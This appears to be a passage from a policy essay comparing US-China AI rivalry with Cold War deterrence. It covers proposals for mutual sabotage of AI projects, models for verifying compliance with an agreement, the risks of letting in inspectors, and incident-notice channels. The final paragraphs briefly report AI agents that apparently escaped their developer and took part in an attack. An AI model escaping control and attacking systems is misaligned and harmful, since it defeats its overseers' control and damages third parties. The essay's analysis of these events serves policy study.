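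For these reasons, the closest Soviet parallel is probably the KGB's computer score of Soviet against American power. The score reflected a fear of falling behind, and American chip controls are meant to keep China behind. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports the USCC's finding that China still has much less computing power, mainly because of American export controls. A Chinese official who kept such a score would see the United States deliberately holding it down. He would probably worry most that American AI could find Chinese submarines and mobile missiles, because that would threaten China's ability to retaliate.

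### Sabotage in the place of pre-emption

Fear of falling behind gave Soviet leaders little reason to attack in any particular week. Some American strategists think AI changes this. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made a bid for sole control of AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first perhaps with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case with strikes on data centres. States would expect this and so would not try. The three men argue that the AI powers are already in roughly this position.

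Hendrycks and colleagues call the sabotage "preventive", which is more accurate than "pre-emptive" because its aim is to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. They mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, which Chinese strategists are unlikely to have forgotten. MAIM still resembles pre-emption in Soviet doctrine in one respect, because a government would act on what its intelligence services believe before the danger arrives, and false beliefs would have the same effect as true ones.

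The threshold *F*/*W* for a nuclear first strike has a counterpart for sabotaging a rival's AGI programme. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will gain lasting dominance if left alone, *W* the loss if it does, *F* the expected loss from the sabotage and any retaliation, and *e* the share of the danger that sabotage removes. Sabotage reduces expected losses when *p* > *F*/(*eW*).

Suppose that *W* is 100 and the loss from a war is 200. If covert sabotage has a 1 in 50 chance of starting a war and removes half the danger, *F* is 4 and the threshold is 4/50, or 8 per cent. If a missile strike has a 1 in 4 chance of starting a war and removes four-fifths of the danger, *F* is 50 and the threshold is 50/80, or about 63 per cent.

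These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds is probably real. Covert sabotage seems to carry little risk, so a leader might order it on evidence far too weak to justify a nuclear strike. A worst-case assessment in effect treats *p* as close to 1, which would exceed both thresholds.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out conditions that MAIM would have to meet. States would need clear red lines that they could monitor, such as training a model that reaches some advanced level of hacking ability. Laboratories would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to see progress and interfere with it. Wildeford doubts the whole idea in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if the laboratories became very hard to hack, deterrence would depend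 only on threats of missile attack and would be dangerously unstable. In that case, on the invented figures above, a state would need much stronger evidence before it acted, but acting would be far more likely to start a war.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, calling the threat "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published by AI Frontiers, answers that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". It adds that intelligence agencies and cyber commands would spy on rival projects and plan attacks on them anyway, and that Chinese analysts are surely as aware of the stakes as American ones.

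This is right about the planning, which is routine work for such agencies. The argument about self-defence is weaker, because it depends on knowing that the other side is pursuing dominance. A Chinese reader could apply that argument to the first line of the AI Action Plan, though White House officials at the time mostly used "dominance" to mean selling American technology to the world. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to superintelligence to be more dangerous than the nuclear arms race, partly for this sort of reason (*The Manhattan Trap*, summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*).

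Other RAND writers would rather make sabotage unnecessary. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger to a belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks, as the superpowers once protected their missiles.

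A country that expected to survive a rival's lead could wait for better evidence. But *Against racing to AGI* predicts that making laboratories harder to sabotage would leave missiles as the only threat. The disagreement is over whether a government that could not sabotage its rival would give up the idea or turn to something worse. Changing what leaders believe about first-mover advantage would help in either case, which is a good argument for the part of Frelinger and Mueller's diagnosis that concerns belief.

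### Inspectors and target lists

An agreement to limit AI projects would need a way to check that both sides were complying, and worst-case assessment makes this much harder. Let *B* be what a state gains from an agreement, *L* its loss if the other side cheats without being caught, *q* the probability that the other side tries to cheat, and *d* the probability of catching it in time. The agreement is worth having when *q*(1 − *d*)*L* < *B*, which means that *d* must exceed 1 − *B*/(*qL*). If *B* is 10 and *L* is 1,000, a state that puts *q* at 2% needs a better than 50% chance of catching cheating in time, while a state that assumes the other side will certainly try to cheat needs a better than 99% chance.

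| How likely the state thinks cheating is | Detection it would require |
|---|---|
| Certain (worst case) | More than 99% |
| 5% | More than 80% |
| 1% | Almost any |

No inspectors could promise to find 99 per cent of hidden computing projects. A government that treated cheating as certain would therefore reject almost any agreement, and might take the other side's objections to more inspections as further evidence of cheating. Treating cheating as certain also ignores deterrence, because a state that faced an 80 per cent chance of exposure would often decide not to cheat. Worst-case reasoning can defeat inspection altogether. When Team B assessed Soviet submarine detection, for example, its members found the absence of evidence suspicious.

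The state that admits the inspectors has a different worry, which is that what they learn could be used against it. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower would let the other photograph its territory from the air. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, rejected it as spying. His objection was partly an excuse, but photographs that could reassure Washington could also help it choose targets.

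Chinese officials would have specific grounds for a similar fear. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend "transparency into datacenters" to keep deterrence stable, and list "Prepare cyberattacks for AI datacenters" among the technical tasks involved. Three months after their paper, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded, helped to publish the addresses of the 207 Chinese data centres. A RYAN analyst could easily have connected the addresses to the paper's proposals, although the report was aimed at businesses that wanted to avoid dealing with the Chinese military, and there is no evidence that anyone compiled it as a target list.

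The addresses are public, but inspectors would learn more sensitive information, such as which building holds the largest cluster, how it gets its power and cooling, and where its security is weak. An agreement could let them count chips and read electricity meters without seeing the building's layout, or it could use inspectors from a country that neither government regards as an enemy. Each restriction would also make cheating harder to detect, so only a government that did not already assume the worst would accept it.

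### What a notice would say

The agreements of 1986 and 1988 on notice of military exercises and missile launches covered events that could be mistaken for an attack. Notice of a training run could not reassure in the same way. If Washington told Beijing that an American company was about to begin the largest training run in history, it would confirm that what Beijing feared was going ahead. The notice might still be worth giving, since a surprise would be worse.

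Better counterparts would be events that look more alarming than they are, such as withheld models, sudden pauses and escaped agents. A useful notice would identify the model, explain the decision, say how long it was likely to last and name an outside body that had checked this information. The red lines proposed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and the "clearly communicated escalation ladders" proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues concern what would provoke a response, so a government could use them to identify the events that most needed explaining. The closest arrangement the two governments have agreed on is the incident channel of September 2026, whose terms they have not defined.

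Even a well-designed channel would face two problems that the Cold War agreements largely avoided. A government planning a cyberattack would have reason to claim falsely that some agents had escaped by accident, and the channel has no inspectors to check. The government may also not know the facts. NATO always knew when it was holding an exercise, but after the Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July, OpenAI took another week to find that the agents were probably its own, which would have made a rule requiring notice within 24 hours impossible to keep.
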